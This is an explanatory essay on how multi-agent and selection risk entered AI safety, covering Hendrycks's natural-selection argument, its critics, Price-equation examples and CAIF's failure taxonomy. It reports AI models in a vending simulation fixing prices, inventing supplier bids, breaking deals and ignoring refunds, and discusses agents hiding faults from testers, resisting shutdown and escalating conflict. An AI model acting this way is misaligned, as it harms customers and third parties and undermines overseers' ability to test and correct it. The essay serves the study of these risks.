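# The research groups and reports that brought multi-agent and selection risk into AI safety, 2023–2025

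## Multi-agent and selection risk, and where they stood at the start of 2023

Multi-agent risk and selection risk are dangers that arise among artificial intelligence (AI) systems rather than within any single one. Multi-agent risk comes from systems acting on one another. Selection risk comes from competition, which keeps and copies some systems and discards others, and may favour traits that harm people. AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent serious harm from AI, gave little attention to either before 2023. Over the next three years, a few organisations and scattered university researchers persuaded others in the field to take both seriously.

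### A market of vending machines

In the summer of 2026 the testing company Andon Labs published the results of a simulation in which three AI models ran competing vending machines on a busy San Francisco street for a year. The models, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, each came from a different company and could email one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 once the others had agreed (TechCrunch, quoted in Reece 2026). Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it invented supplier bids, broke agreements with its rivals and ignored complaints that should have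 led to refunds.

If the owner of the machine wanted unhappy customers repaid, an agent that ignores them has a fault that an inspector could find by examining that agent alone. Single-system alignment means removing such faults so that one AI system pursues the goals its makers or users intend. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use "alignment" in this narrow sense in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF). They point out that some writers also want an aligned system's conduct to be good as well as obedient.

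The price floor raises a different problem. Imagine two agents from different companies that pay every refund, tell no lies and do just what their owners ask, which is to run a profitable machine. Each finds that holding at $2.15 pays better than a price war, so each holds. Customers now pay 65 cents above the wholesale price on every bottle, and the inspector who looks at either agent by itself finds nothing wrong. A multi-agent risk is one that arises, or becomes much worse or different in kind, when several AI agents interact. Hammond and colleagues leave out any harm that could come about in essentially the same way with a single system. (In the actual simulation Sol's double-dealing was, if anything, good for customers, since it took a cent off the agreed price.)

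The selection argument is that competition among varied AI systems will spread whatever traits help a system persist or multiply, including traits harmful to people. If the owners chose agents for a second year by their final balances, they would renew the agent that made $11,182 and drop the others. That agent would then run more machines than in the first year, even though no owner asked it to ignore refunds or invent bids. Andon Labs ran no such second round, so its test illustrates the selection argument but doesn't test it. The ranking also doesn't show that the agent made its money by ignoring refunds.

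### When selection occurs

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, takes the conditions for natural selection from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. There are three of them:

- Variation: the individuals in a population differ in their traits.
- Retention: each new version of an individual tends to resemble the version before it.
- Differential fitness: different variants spread at different rates.

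Together the Lewontin conditions are enough for natural selection to occur, and none of them requires genes or living things, so they can apply to software. Suppose that one vending machine in ten runs on an agent that ignores refunds, and that at each yearly renewal every such machine gives rise to 1.2 times as many successors as a machine with an honest agent. The odds that a given machine runs the refund-ignoring agent start at 1 to 9 and grow by a factor of 1.2 a year, so after *n* renewals they are 1.2ⁿ/9. That agent runs about half the machines after twelve renewals and about nine in ten after twenty-four, even though no agent has changed its behaviour. The steady drift stops if any one condition is removed, whether by giving every machine the same agent, choosing each year's agents with no regard to the last year's, or letting both kinds multiply equally.

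The conditions guarantee that some variant will spread, but not which one. If customers desert machines that withhold refunds, the factor falls below 1 and, by the same arithmetic, honest machines spread instead. The conditions therefore don't show whether competition among AI systems rewards traits that harm people. Hendrycks argues separately that it will tend to reward selfish traits.

### Structure and competition

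Multi-agent and selection arguments are both structural, meaning that they place the danger in incentives and in relations between actors rather than in one system's faults or one person's malice. The term "structural" owes much to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), which objected to sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse. Sorting them this way draws attention to the last step in a chain of causes, a careless engineer or a person who meant harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask instead what would have happened had that one actor behaved differently. They argue that in many situations the risk would have stayed much the same, just as an avalanche depends more on the steepness of the slope than on what set it off.

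Their main example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad compared with its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

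Competition helped cause that death, but natural selection did not. Nobody copied the car with the disabled brake, and no population of cars shifted towards it. Selection pressure is anything that makes some variants spread and others disappear. Hammond and colleagues distinguish it from competitive pressure because competitive pressure can exist where nothing adapts. A race between companies is therefore not enough to show that selection is acting on their products.

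### Why safety research studied one system at a time

By 2022 nearly all technical safety research dealt with a single AI system, often instructed by a single human. CAIF gives two reasons for this in the report by Hammond and colleagues. Companies rarely deployed groups of advanced agents, and they closely controlled the ones they did deploy, as in automated warehouses. Researchers also had not solved the problem of making even one advanced system behave safely, and a setting with many agents is strictly more complex. Critch and Krueger (2020) had already made a point similar to the second reason in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, saying that the case of one human and one system is easier to think about but still hard in many domains.

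The point about rarity holds for advanced agents, but simpler programs had been interacting in markets for years. Critch and Krueger cite the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices that they trace to competing firms' trading algorithms. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that multi-agent failures were "already occurring, largely unnoticed". The difficulty of the single-system problem probably explains more than rarity does.

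Commercial incentives probably mattered too, at least inside the companies. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They counted 31 on better use of human feedback in training, 19 on mechanistic interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and none on multi-agent safety. Research on human feedback is commercially useful because it makes a chatbot more helpful and less likely to embarrass its maker. Delaney and colleagues saw no comparable incentive for multi-agent safety and did not expect one to appear, so they suggested progress might be slow without money or effort from governments, philanthropists, civil society or universities.

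Their count of zero needs careful interpretation because they put each paper in only one category, they could not count unpublished work, and more than half of the period they covered falls after the start of 2023. DeepMind had published general research on interactions between agents, though by their count none of it was about safety.

### Precursors

Three earlier works recur in the later reports. Manheim's 2019 journal article classified the ways in which agents that each optimise an imperfect measure of success can fail because of one another. The simplest is "accidental steering", in which each agent pushes a shared measure by less than some safe limit, but their combined pushes exceed it. Beyond that limit, the measure no longer tracks the real goal, and further efforts to raise the measure damage the goal. This can happen even if no agent intends harm. Manheim considered multi-agent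 failures critical in the present and called for more work on them, but accepted the common view in the field that a single dominant AI was the more important source of existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival or long-term future.

Critch and Krueger gave reasons to doubt that the case of one human and one AI system would last. They argued, in what they call the multiplicity thesis, that soon after someone finds a way for one person to delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, other people will have incentives to acquire and share control of it, or to build more like it. Outsiders will want a say in such a consequential system, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and rival laboratories have strong incentives to reproduce what they have seen.

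Critch and Krueger also set out the case for waiting until many AI systems are in use before preparing for the risks they pose together. People have sometimes coordinated well once a danger was plain. For example, countries signed the Montreal Protocol against ozone-destroying chemicals in 1987, 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. The counterexamples are the flash crash and the First World War, in which generals used outdated tactics against machine guns and mustard gas. Critch and Krueger do not claim to know which precedent fits AI. They recommend technical preparation as a precaution, and say that this is a value judgement.

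*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) named the field of cooperative AI and gave it a positive aim, to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. Alignment deals with "vertical" problems, in which one party is entitled to have its way, while cooperative AI deals mainly with "horizontal" problems, in which several parties have preferences that count. Perfect alignment would not solve horizontal problems such as bargaining, trust, credible communication and commitment.

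Dafoe and colleagues also give a reason why existing research on multi-agent games had been of limited help. Machine learning had become famous for contests such as chess, Go and two-player poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss. These games are mathematically convenient because an efficient algorithm can find a strategy with a guaranteed worst case, but the players have nothing to gain by cooperating. In a rough keyword count, they found that about 10–15% of machine-learning papers' citations to multi-agent work were to studies of pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics papers.

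### The carriers and their main texts

Four carriers took these ideas further from 2023. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a non-profit research and advocacy organisation in San Francisco, directed by Dan Hendrycks. CAIF is a charity that supports research on cooperation involving AI systems. The Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) is a research group at Charles University in Prague, where Jan Kulveit works. The fourth carrier is a loose set of academic researchers on evolution and complex systems, who have no common organisation. Their main texts came out in this order:

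- March 2023: Hendrycks, at CAIS, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition will favour selfish AI systems.
- June 2023: Hendrycks and two CAIS colleagues publish a survey of catastrophic AI risks that places AI races beside malicious use, organisational failures and rogue AIs.
- January 2025: Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces the human participation on which they depend.
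- February 2025: CAIF issues *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which classifies the ways in which groups of agents fail.
- September 2025: the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg ask, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, whether humans and AI could become a new evolutionary individual.

In 2023, CAIF's researchers held preliminary discussions with members of the British government's AI safety body. They also ran a hackathon with the research organisation Apart Research, and drew on it for some of the case studies in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. The CAIS and CAIF projects therefore began within months of each other, although their reports came out almost two years apart.

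### What counts as respectable

Four signs show whether an argument of this kind has become respectable. Recognised venues publish it, which for a scientific claim means above all peer-reviewed journals and conferences. Official bodies and AI laboratories use it as a category when they list risks or plan research. Funders pay people to work on it. And critics answer it in detail rather than ignoring it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a late example of such criticism, examines two accounts of gradual disempowerment, one of them by Kulveit and colleagues, and questions the mechanisms on which they rely. These signs show only that people take an argument seriously, and an argument that meets all four can still be false.

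## The Center for AI Safety's natural selection argument

In March 2023, Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, published a paper for a wide audience arguing that AI risk can arise from competition and copying alone. In his reading, most earlier accounts of AI risk begin with a flaw in the training of a single system.

The argument has two premises:

- Natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the safety measures that would otherwise decide which systems survive.
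- Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.

Hendrycks concludes from these premises that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. The premises support only the weaker conclusion that this may happen, since one of them is that natural selection *may* dominate. To conclude "probably", Hendrycks needs the stronger premise in his lecture slides on the same argument, that natural selection *will* dominate.

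Hendrycks uses a hypothetical story to show how the process might run. Companies give their agents goals together with side-constraints such as "don't break the law", but less responsible companies write "don't get caught breaking the law" instead. An agent under the looser rule has more options than a strict one, so it performs better over many tasks, and rival companies copy it. Supervisors check its work carefully at first, then less and less as months pass without a mistake, because checking costs money. Eventually AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, and people lose their influence over what the next generation is like.

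An agent with more options does not always get better results, though. A bank might pay extra for an agent that cannot break the law, because the bank would be blamed for any violation. A less constrained agent wins only where its buyers gain from the violations or fail to notice them.

### Selfishness without intent

Hendrycks uses "selfishness" to mean behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others. An animal's information is its genes, while an AI system's could be code or habits that later systems copy. Behaviour can be selfish in this sense whatever the agent's motives. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it along with the fluke. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which accounts for about a quarter of cub deaths. Neither animal intends to have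 as many descendants as possible, but selection has made both behave as though they did.

The definition is broad enough that an AI system that automates a task and leaves someone jobless has often behaved selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), CAIS's general survey, repeats the argument and also calls AI systems selfish if they help people build smarter but less interpretable successors. A combine harvester that sold well because it replaced farm workers would seem to be selfish too. Hendrycks does not regard such machines as the same kind of threat, because they are not agents and because many evolving things cannot exist without people.

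This broad definition of selfishness makes the second premise easier to establish but the conclusion less alarming. A capable agent would threaten people if it deceived them, gathered power and resisted being switched off. In an appendix, Hendrycks accepts that selfishness in his sense does not entail power-seeking or self-preservation, and that either can lower an agent's fitness. For example, an agent that hoards resources may leave fewer successors than one that uses them to create similar agents. Hendrycks therefore has to show that competition will reward the dangerous traits in particular.

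### How AI meets the Lewontin conditions

The argument that natural selection acts on AI depends on variation, retention and differential fitness. On variation, Hendrycks expects many AI systems that improve step by step, rather than one nearly all-powerful system that appears overnight in a single laboratory. He expects many because armies, companies and people who need an assistant want different things from an agent. Developers also have a reason to keep a variety of models, since several different models together tend to give more accurate answers than one alone.

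Retention can happen when developers copy a model outright, adapt an existing one or imitate a competitor's. Even when they train a model from scratch, they reuse the designs, data and training environments that worked before. This makes the condition very easy to meet, but the argument holds only if the harmful trait itself carries over, not just a general resemblance. If each new round of training removed the trait, it would not persist in the population, however much code the models shared.

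Differential fitness arises because people adopt some systems more than others. Useful systems spread, and so do systems that only seem useful. Hendrycks points out that when people reward a model for answers they believe to be true, they can end up rewarding it for telling them what they expect to hear. He also compares two hypothetical systems, one easy to switch off and the other so embedded in daily operations that removing it would be inconvenient. The second is more likely to be in use years later. Influence and money may also help an agent do its job, which gives people a reason to copy agents that acquire them.

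All this shows that selection will act on AI, but not that it will dominate. Hendrycks bases the stronger claim mainly on the history of the technology. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero, a later program, taught itself by playing millions of games. It was stronger and could learn other games too, but nobody could tell from its code why it chose a particular move. Large language models then acquired abilities that their makers had not planned and discovered only after release, and users soon got ChatGPT to explain how to build a bomb. At each stage, developers gave up some of their ability to understand and control their systems in exchange for better performance.

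That history supports the claim that competition can weaken safety properties. It is much weaker evidence of selfishness, because a system can be opaque without spreading at anyone's expense. Hendrycks also stresses speed, because evolution depends on the number of generations, and AI systems might pass through many within one human generation. But speed would help good traits spread as quickly as bad ones.

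### Why cooperation might not extend to people

Natural selection has produced plenty of altruism. Vampire bats, for instance, feed blood to hungry companions. Hendrycks accepts such cases and asks whether the mechanisms behind them would lead AI systems to treat people well.

One mechanism is reciprocity, in which individuals help those who will help them in return, or help to earn a good reputation. It works only while each side has something to offer. AI systems far more capable than any human would gain little from a person's help, much as people gain little from cooperating with ravens, although AI systems might keep helping each other.

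In kin selection, an animal can spread copies of its own genes by helping relatives that share them, even at some cost to itself. Biologists usually write the condition as rb > c, where r is the relatedness of the two animals, b is the benefit to the one that receives help and c is the cost to the helper. (Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but this does not affect his argument.) Between a person and an AI system r is close to zero, so selection would not favour helping the person, even at a small cost to the system. Hendrycks observes that humans are far more closely related to cows than to AI systems, and that this has not made people kind to cows. Two copies of one model have almost everything in common, so kin selection would lead AI systems to favour one another.

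Group selection, in which groups of cooperators beat groups of individualists, fails to protect people for a similar reason. Once people contributed nothing, a mixed group of people and AI systems would lose to a group of AI systems alone. Chimpanzees are often generous within their own troop but vicious towards other troops. Gardner (2020) explains in *Price's equation made clear* that kin selection and group selection are two ways of dividing up the same mathematical quantity. On that view, Hendrycks has ruled out a single protection described in two ways.

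Hendrycks also doubts that more intelligent AI systems would reason their way to kindness. That would require that reason can discover moral truths, that these truths are good for humans, and that AI systems act on them. An AI system convinced that it should maximise total pleasure might decide to replace people with digital minds that use less space and energy.

These arguments are fairly persuasive about AI systems that no longer need people. They apply much less to the period before that, while people own the computers and decide which systems to copy. During that period, a system spreads only if it satisfies those people, whether or not it has any reason of its own to cooperate.

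### The remedies and their weaknesses

Hendrycks proposes using several safeguards together, hoping that each will stop some of what the others let through. He concedes that all of them have weaknesses.

*Objectives* are the goals and rewards that developers use in training. Agents often find ways to score well without doing what their designers wanted. In one boat-racing game, a program learned to score points by circling the same three targets. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race. Goals that seem good can also do harm if an AI system pursues them too single-mindedly. Hendrycks suggests a "moral parliament", in which simulated delegates for rival moral theories bargain over what the agent should do. Each theory gets seats in proportion to how likely it is to be true. He thinks the parliament would make extreme behaviour less likely but would not guarantee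 safety.

Another weakness of objectives is that they can reward an AI system for passing a test without rewarding good behaviour elsewhere. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that cut their emissions only during official tests. An AI system might likewise learn to recognise tests and behave well only during them.

*Internal safety* means looking inside the system or building restraints into it. Hendrycks discusses checks on whether a model reports its beliefs honestly, automated inspection of its workings, and an "artificial conscience", a separate module that blocks immoral actions. Honesty checks fail if the system has deceived itself, as people easily do. In one survey, 94% of academics said they were in the top half of their field. Inspection may fail because neural networks are too complicated to understand.

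*Institutions* are needed because well-designed agents can still produce bad results together. Hendrycks proposes a "Leviathan", a coalition of AI systems that combine against any system that tries to dominate the rest. It would be useless if one system were stronger than all the others combined, and disastrous if the members colluded against people. He also wants governments to regulate AI as they do aviation, where deaths on US commercial flights fell by 95% in twenty years. Aviation rules mostly followed fatal accidents, but he thinks AI rules would have to come before the accidents.

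Two of Hendrycks's closing recommendations concern selection directly. He urges companies and countries to cooperate to remove the competitive pressure altogether. He also advises against giving AI systems rights for the next several decades, because rights would limit people's ability to decide which systems spread, an ability he assumes they still have.

### The Price equation and "a question of degree"

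Hendrycks claims that his argument makes AI risk "a question of degree". Natural selection is certain once the Lewontin conditions hold, he says, so only its intensity remains in doubt. The Price equation, named after the population geneticist George Price, helps to show what the degree depends on:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

The symbols have these meanings:

- z is the amount of some trait that an agent has, z̄ is the average amount in the population, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from one round of copying to the next.
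- w is an agent's fitness, the number of copies it leaves, and w̄ is the average fitness.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which equals the average of w × z minus w̄ × z̄. It is positive when agents with more of the trait leave more copies.
- Δz is the average amount of the trait in an agent's copies minus the amount in the agent itself.
- E(wΔz) is the average of w × Δz over all the agents, so that agents with many copies count for more.

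The first term is the part of the change due to selection, and the second is the part due to transmission, meaning any consistent difference between agents and their copies. Hendrycks's textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025), gives an equivalent version in which fitness is already divided by its average.

In an example with invented numbers, half of all agents are loosely constrained, like those told only not to get caught, and have z = 1. The other half are strictly constrained and have z = 0. Each loose agent leaves 1.2 copies and each strict agent leaves 1.0, so w̄ is 1.1. If every copy matches its original, the transmission term is zero. The average of w × z is 0.6 and w̄ × z̄ is 0.55, so the covariance is 0.05. Dividing by 1.1 gives an increase of about 0.045, which raises the share of loose agents from 50% to 54.5% in one round. After ten rounds, the share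 is about 86%.

If developers find and correct 10% of the loose copies in each round, Δz for a loose agent becomes −0.1, and the transmission term is 0.5 × 1.2 × (−0.1)/1.1, or about −0.055. This slightly outweighs the gain from selection, so the share of loose agents falls to 49.1%.

The share of loose agents levels off at 40%. At that point the average agent leaves 1.08 copies, while a loose agent leaves 1.2, of which 1.08 are still loose after correction, so loose agents just keep pace with the population. To eliminate them, developers would have to correct more than one in six loose copies (16.7%), so that each loose agent left fewer than one loose copy on average.

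The result is sensitive to how much the loose agents gain. If they left 1.5 copies each instead of 1.2, the same 10% correction would leave them with 70% of the population, and developers would have to correct more than a third of the copies to eliminate them. If they left only 1.05, correcting 5% would be enough. All these populations begin with variation, retention and differential fitness, but the harmful trait takes over in some, persists at a steady level in others and vanishes in the rest. Hendrycks is right that intensity matters, but he goes too far in his slides when he says that the only question is one of degree and not whether the hazard will emerge at all, because at a low enough intensity no hazard of this kind emerges.

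Hendrycks argues that selection becomes more intense as competition and variation increase, and the equation supports this. Gardner shows that the covariance equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the line relating fitness to the trait. In the example, the slope is 0.2, the difference between the fitness values of 1.2 and 1.0. The variance is greatest when the population is evenly split. If only one agent in a hundred were loose at the start, the loose type would gain about 0.2 percentage points in the first round, compared with 4.5 from an even split.

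Hendrycks's textbook presents the equation as a way to predict how common a trait will become, once we know how far each Lewontin condition holds. Gardner is more cautious. The equation is an identity that follows from the definitions of its terms and is true of any change, so a forecast also needs a model of why agents leave the copies they do. The forecast in the example comes entirely from the invented figures of 1.2 copies and 10% correction, and Hendrycks estimates neither for real AI systems.

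### The domestication objection

In *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet the Lewontin conditions but deny that selfish AI systems are the likely result. Their reply draws on "Darwinian spaces", a concept from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith. He places processes on several scales rather than sorting them into Darwinian and non-Darwinian. The scales include how faithfully individuals copy themselves and how far their success depends on their own features rather than luck. Some processes are textbook examples of natural selection, while others only just qualify, such as empires that grow or shrink but have no clear offspring, or computer viruses that spread without mutating.

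Boudry and Friederich place AI closer to a marginal case of natural selection for several reasons. Most animals inherit their traits from their parents, but AI developers also borrow ideas from competitors and openly published models. This horizontal transmission mixes the lines of descent that selection works on. Engineers also design improvements with some idea of their effects and can replace a whole system at once, whereas typical biological evolution proceeds by small, undirected changes. Finally, people choose which systems to keep.

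Horizontal transmission is the weakest of these points. Bacteria often pass genes to one another sideways, and they still evolve resistance to antibiotics. If a harmful trick made money, borrowing would carry it from company to company faster than inheritance could. Directed design is a better objection, although it depends on how well engineers understand what they are changing. Boudry and Friederich admit that deep learning systems are largely opaque, but reply that breeders tamed animals for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. (Breeding also went wrong at times, as when domesticated potatoes turned poisonous.)

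Boudry and Friederich give most weight to human choice, which they explain through domestication. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated when people control its reproduction. Dogs vary, inherit traits and leave different numbers of offspring, so they satisfy all three Lewontin conditions. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because breeders chose meek dogs and killed, or refused to breed from, dogs that attacked people. Boudry and Friederich say that AI systems are in the same position, because people decide which systems to build, release and withdraw. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making altered copies of itself and competing in the wild. A domesticated system need not be safe, since the result depends on what the breeders want. Breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill.

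Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He uses Lewontin's broad sense, which includes deliberate breeding, to argue that natural selection acts on AI. But his evidence that it produces selfishness comes from animals such as lions and flukes, which nobody bred. They call selection without a breeder "blind". They grant that one could describe a spaniel's genes as selfishly using floppy ears to manipulate breeders, but say this description explains nothing more and gives no reason to think spaniels are dangerous.

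Boudry and Friederich argue that competition between companies does not stop the breeders from choosing which traits to select. They cite aviation and nuclear power, which both became safer while firms competed. Airlines had to satisfy nervous passengers and strict regulators. After the bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures, the legal settlements helped to bankrupt the company. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has so many uses that regulators cannot list all the ways it might fail, and that its workings are harder to understand than a reactor's. In their view, neither difference gives selfish systems an advantage.

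Another difference counts against them more. Consumer choice pushes companies towards safety only to the extent that consumers suffer from the danger and can see it. An air crash is public and kills the airline's own customers, so passengers have good reason to avoid a dangerous airline. An AI agent that lies to a supplier on its owner's behalf harms someone who did not buy it, and the owner may never find out, or may be pleased.

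The same issue arises with deception. Hendrycks argued that clever agents can hide their selfish traits from the people who select them. Boudry and Friederich call this close to circular, because an agent with a motive to hide its selfishness must already be selfish. Their objection holds for agents that scheme on purpose, but Hendrycks's definition does not require a purpose. If some variants misbehave only in situations the testers never thought of, testers will pass them and reject variants that misbehave during testing, so testing will favour hidden faults. Boudry and Friederich also argue, more strongly, that for deception to evolve in the Darwinian way, it would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting effectively against it. How likely that is depends on the share of faults developers catch, which is 10% in the worked example.

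### What the objection defeats

Hendrycks answered the appeal to breeding in advance, in his 2023 appendix. He argued that developers choose under pressure, so they select what keeps them competitive rather than what they would ideally want. He saw little use in separating artificial from natural selection and wrote that "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". In his view, a developer who did select against selfishness might only make a less competitive agent, while someone else built a more selfish one. He added that it may be too late to select at all once people depend on a system.

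Hendrycks's textbook adds that developers are also under evolutionary pressure. OpenAI began as a non-profit and took on a "capped-profit" structure in 2019 because it needed money. Some of its safety-minded staff left to found Anthropic, which then entered the commercial race. Having breeders in charge is little comfort if those who care about safety lose ground or change their ways. But Hendrycks notes that no actual selection takes place in this case. The researchers change their behaviour because they expect to lose if they don't, which is competitive pressure rather than selection pressure. The textbook otherwise restates the 2023 argument, and *Evolutionary Pressures*, the summary on its website, still presents selfish AI systems as the default outcome.

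Boudry and Friederich's objection refutes the second premise as a general rule, because selection in Lewontin's sense does not always tend to produce selfishness, as the example of dogs shows. The first premise holds in a weak form, since both sides agree that selection in this sense acts on AI. But Hendrycks has not established that blind selection, the kind that reliably produces selfish animals, dominates AI development. His reply about pressured developers makes the distinction between blind and deliberate choice less clear, but does not remove it. A company under pressure may release an agent that cheats its customers' rivals, but it still has no reason to want one that resists the company's own orders.

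A narrower argument still holds: people can spread a harmful trait without blind selection, by selecting for something that goes with it, provided that the harm falls on others or stays hidden. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), accepts that users may choose AI systems for their ability to hold attention or to attack, just as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive. He traces the damage to human intentions and objects to calling the systems selfish, though they would be selfish by Hendrycks's behavioural definition. The dispute over such traits is largely about words, but the two disagree in substance about whether competition will produce agents that seek power for themselves.

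Three scientists writing in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026 objected that domestication presumes central control, which nobody has over openly released models. Boudry replies that nobody centrally controlled the domestication of dogs and crops either. Thousands of breeders with different tastes produced many kinds of dog, and a wide range of buyers should make it less likely that AI systems will all converge on selfishness. This is a good answer if different buyers reward different traits, but not if almost all of them reward the same harmful one. In the worked example, suppose developers have eliminated every loose agent except one in a thousand, whose maker corrects nothing. If its type keeps its advantage of 1.2 copies to 1.0, it will make up more than half the population after 38 rounds, however careful everyone else has been. Only a change in that advantage,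 through the law or buyers' preferences, would stop it.

Both sides agree that if AI systems copied themselves without human supervision, varied, and competed for computing power and money over many generations, selection could well produce agents that seek dominance and resist being switched off. Boudry and Friederich compare such systems to domestic animals that have gone feral. They add that very intelligent systems might instead plan their own evolution. Selection would then not be blind, but that would not make the systems safe. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) reports that the exchange led him to take evolutionary dangers more seriously and Friederich to worry about them less, though Friederich still fears other AI catastrophes.

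By 2026 Boudry thought it plausible that some AI systems would eventually go feral, either by accident or because someone released them on purpose. Attempts to wipe them out would favour those that were hardest to find, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. He expected a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. Obedient AI systems would help hunt down the feral ones, so his forecast depends on people keeping most AI systems domesticated.

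## The Cooperative AI Foundation's report on multi-agent risks

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for CAIF by Hammond and colleagues, is about what goes wrong when AI agents interact, whether or not anything is evolving. It sorts the possible failures into three kinds and lists seven conditions that can lead to them. Selection is one of the seven, a smaller part than Hendrycks gives it.

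In their February 2025 report, Hammond and colleagues described groups of advanced agents as relatively rare, but that description is now out of date. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a solution to a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a formal proof that a computer can check. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that the company credited 10,000 of its AI agents, working for 88 hours. But those agents all worked for one company on one task, so they are poor evidence about the many dangers in CAIF's classification that arise between agents answering to different people.

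### Two questions and three failures

The classification depends on two questions: whether the agents share the same objectives, and whether people want them to cooperate. The answers give three kinds of failure:

- Miscoordination: agents with the same objective fail to achieve it together. Driving on the left and driving on the right are both safe rules, but not on the same road.
- Conflict: agents with different but overlapping objectives end up with a result that could have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Economists say that such a result lies off the Pareto frontier. Wars and lawsuits count as conflict in this sense, and so does overfishing.
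- Collusion: agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as sellers do when they fix prices.

Agents with completely opposed objectives have no place among the failures to cooperate, because whatever one of them gains, another loses.

Agents have "the same objective" here only if they want exactly the same outcome, as two members of a relay team can but two runners who each want to win a race do not. People rarely agree so completely, since even teammates may care who gets the credit, but one owner can easily give thousands of AI agents an identical goal, as OpenAI did with its mathematicians.

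The line between conflict and collusion depends on whose interests count. If two vending-machine agents undercut each other until neither makes a profit, they have failed to cooperate, which is bad for their owners. If they hold the price at $2.15 instead, they are colluding at their customers' expense. The agents' behaviour alone doesn't determine which outcome is the failure, so someone has to decide how much cooperation is acceptable in each market.

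Collusion in this sense does not require a secret meeting, and it may not require intent. Many German petrol stations began using adaptive pricing programs in 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite research that found the programs raised margins over wholesale prices by 28% where two stations competed, and by 9% across all markets with more than one station. They take this as strong evidence that the programs had learned to collude. It is some of the best evidence in the report because it comes from a real market, but the programs were much simpler than today's AI agents.

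The evidence on conflict comes mostly from simulations. Hammond and colleagues describe one in which language models controlled eight imaginary countries. All five models tested escalated in some way, even from a neutral start and with peaceful options available.

### Seven conditions that make failure more likely

Hammond and colleagues call these conditions risk factors. Most of them can contribute to more than one kind of failure:

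- Information asymmetries: one side knows something the other does not. The owner of a sound used car may be unable to sell it because buyers have no reason to believe the owner's word.
- Network effects: small changes add up as they pass through many hands. In an experiment for the report, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. It answered about 96% of factual questions correctly at the start, but under 60% by the eighth rewrite.
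- Selection pressures: training, or the choices of developers and users, can favour harmful traits.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents that react to one another can set off a runaway process. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon responded to each other's prices until both were asking $24 million for a biology textbook.
- Commitment and trust: agents that cannot bind themselves to a promise may miss a deal that would suit everyone. But the power to make binding promises is also the power to make binding threats. The Soviet Union built its Perimeter system to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. This made the threat of retaliation believable, but left little chance of stopping a launch once something had triggered it.
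- Emergent agency: a group may have abilities or goals that none of its members has. A single termite cannot build a mound, but a colony can.
- Multi-agent security: large numbers of agents create new means of attack and new targets.

The factors overlap and can act in sequence. A conflict might begin because one side lacked information, grow as each side reacted to the other, and continue because neither could credibly promise to stop.

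The evidence for these risks is uneven. Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents, and they call their discussion of it speculative. They think researchers need new tests and simulations to find out how likely and how severe multi-agent risks are, so their classification identifies possible risks without estimating either.

### What selects AI agents

Hammond and colleagues discuss three processes under the heading of selection pressures, and different people control each of them.

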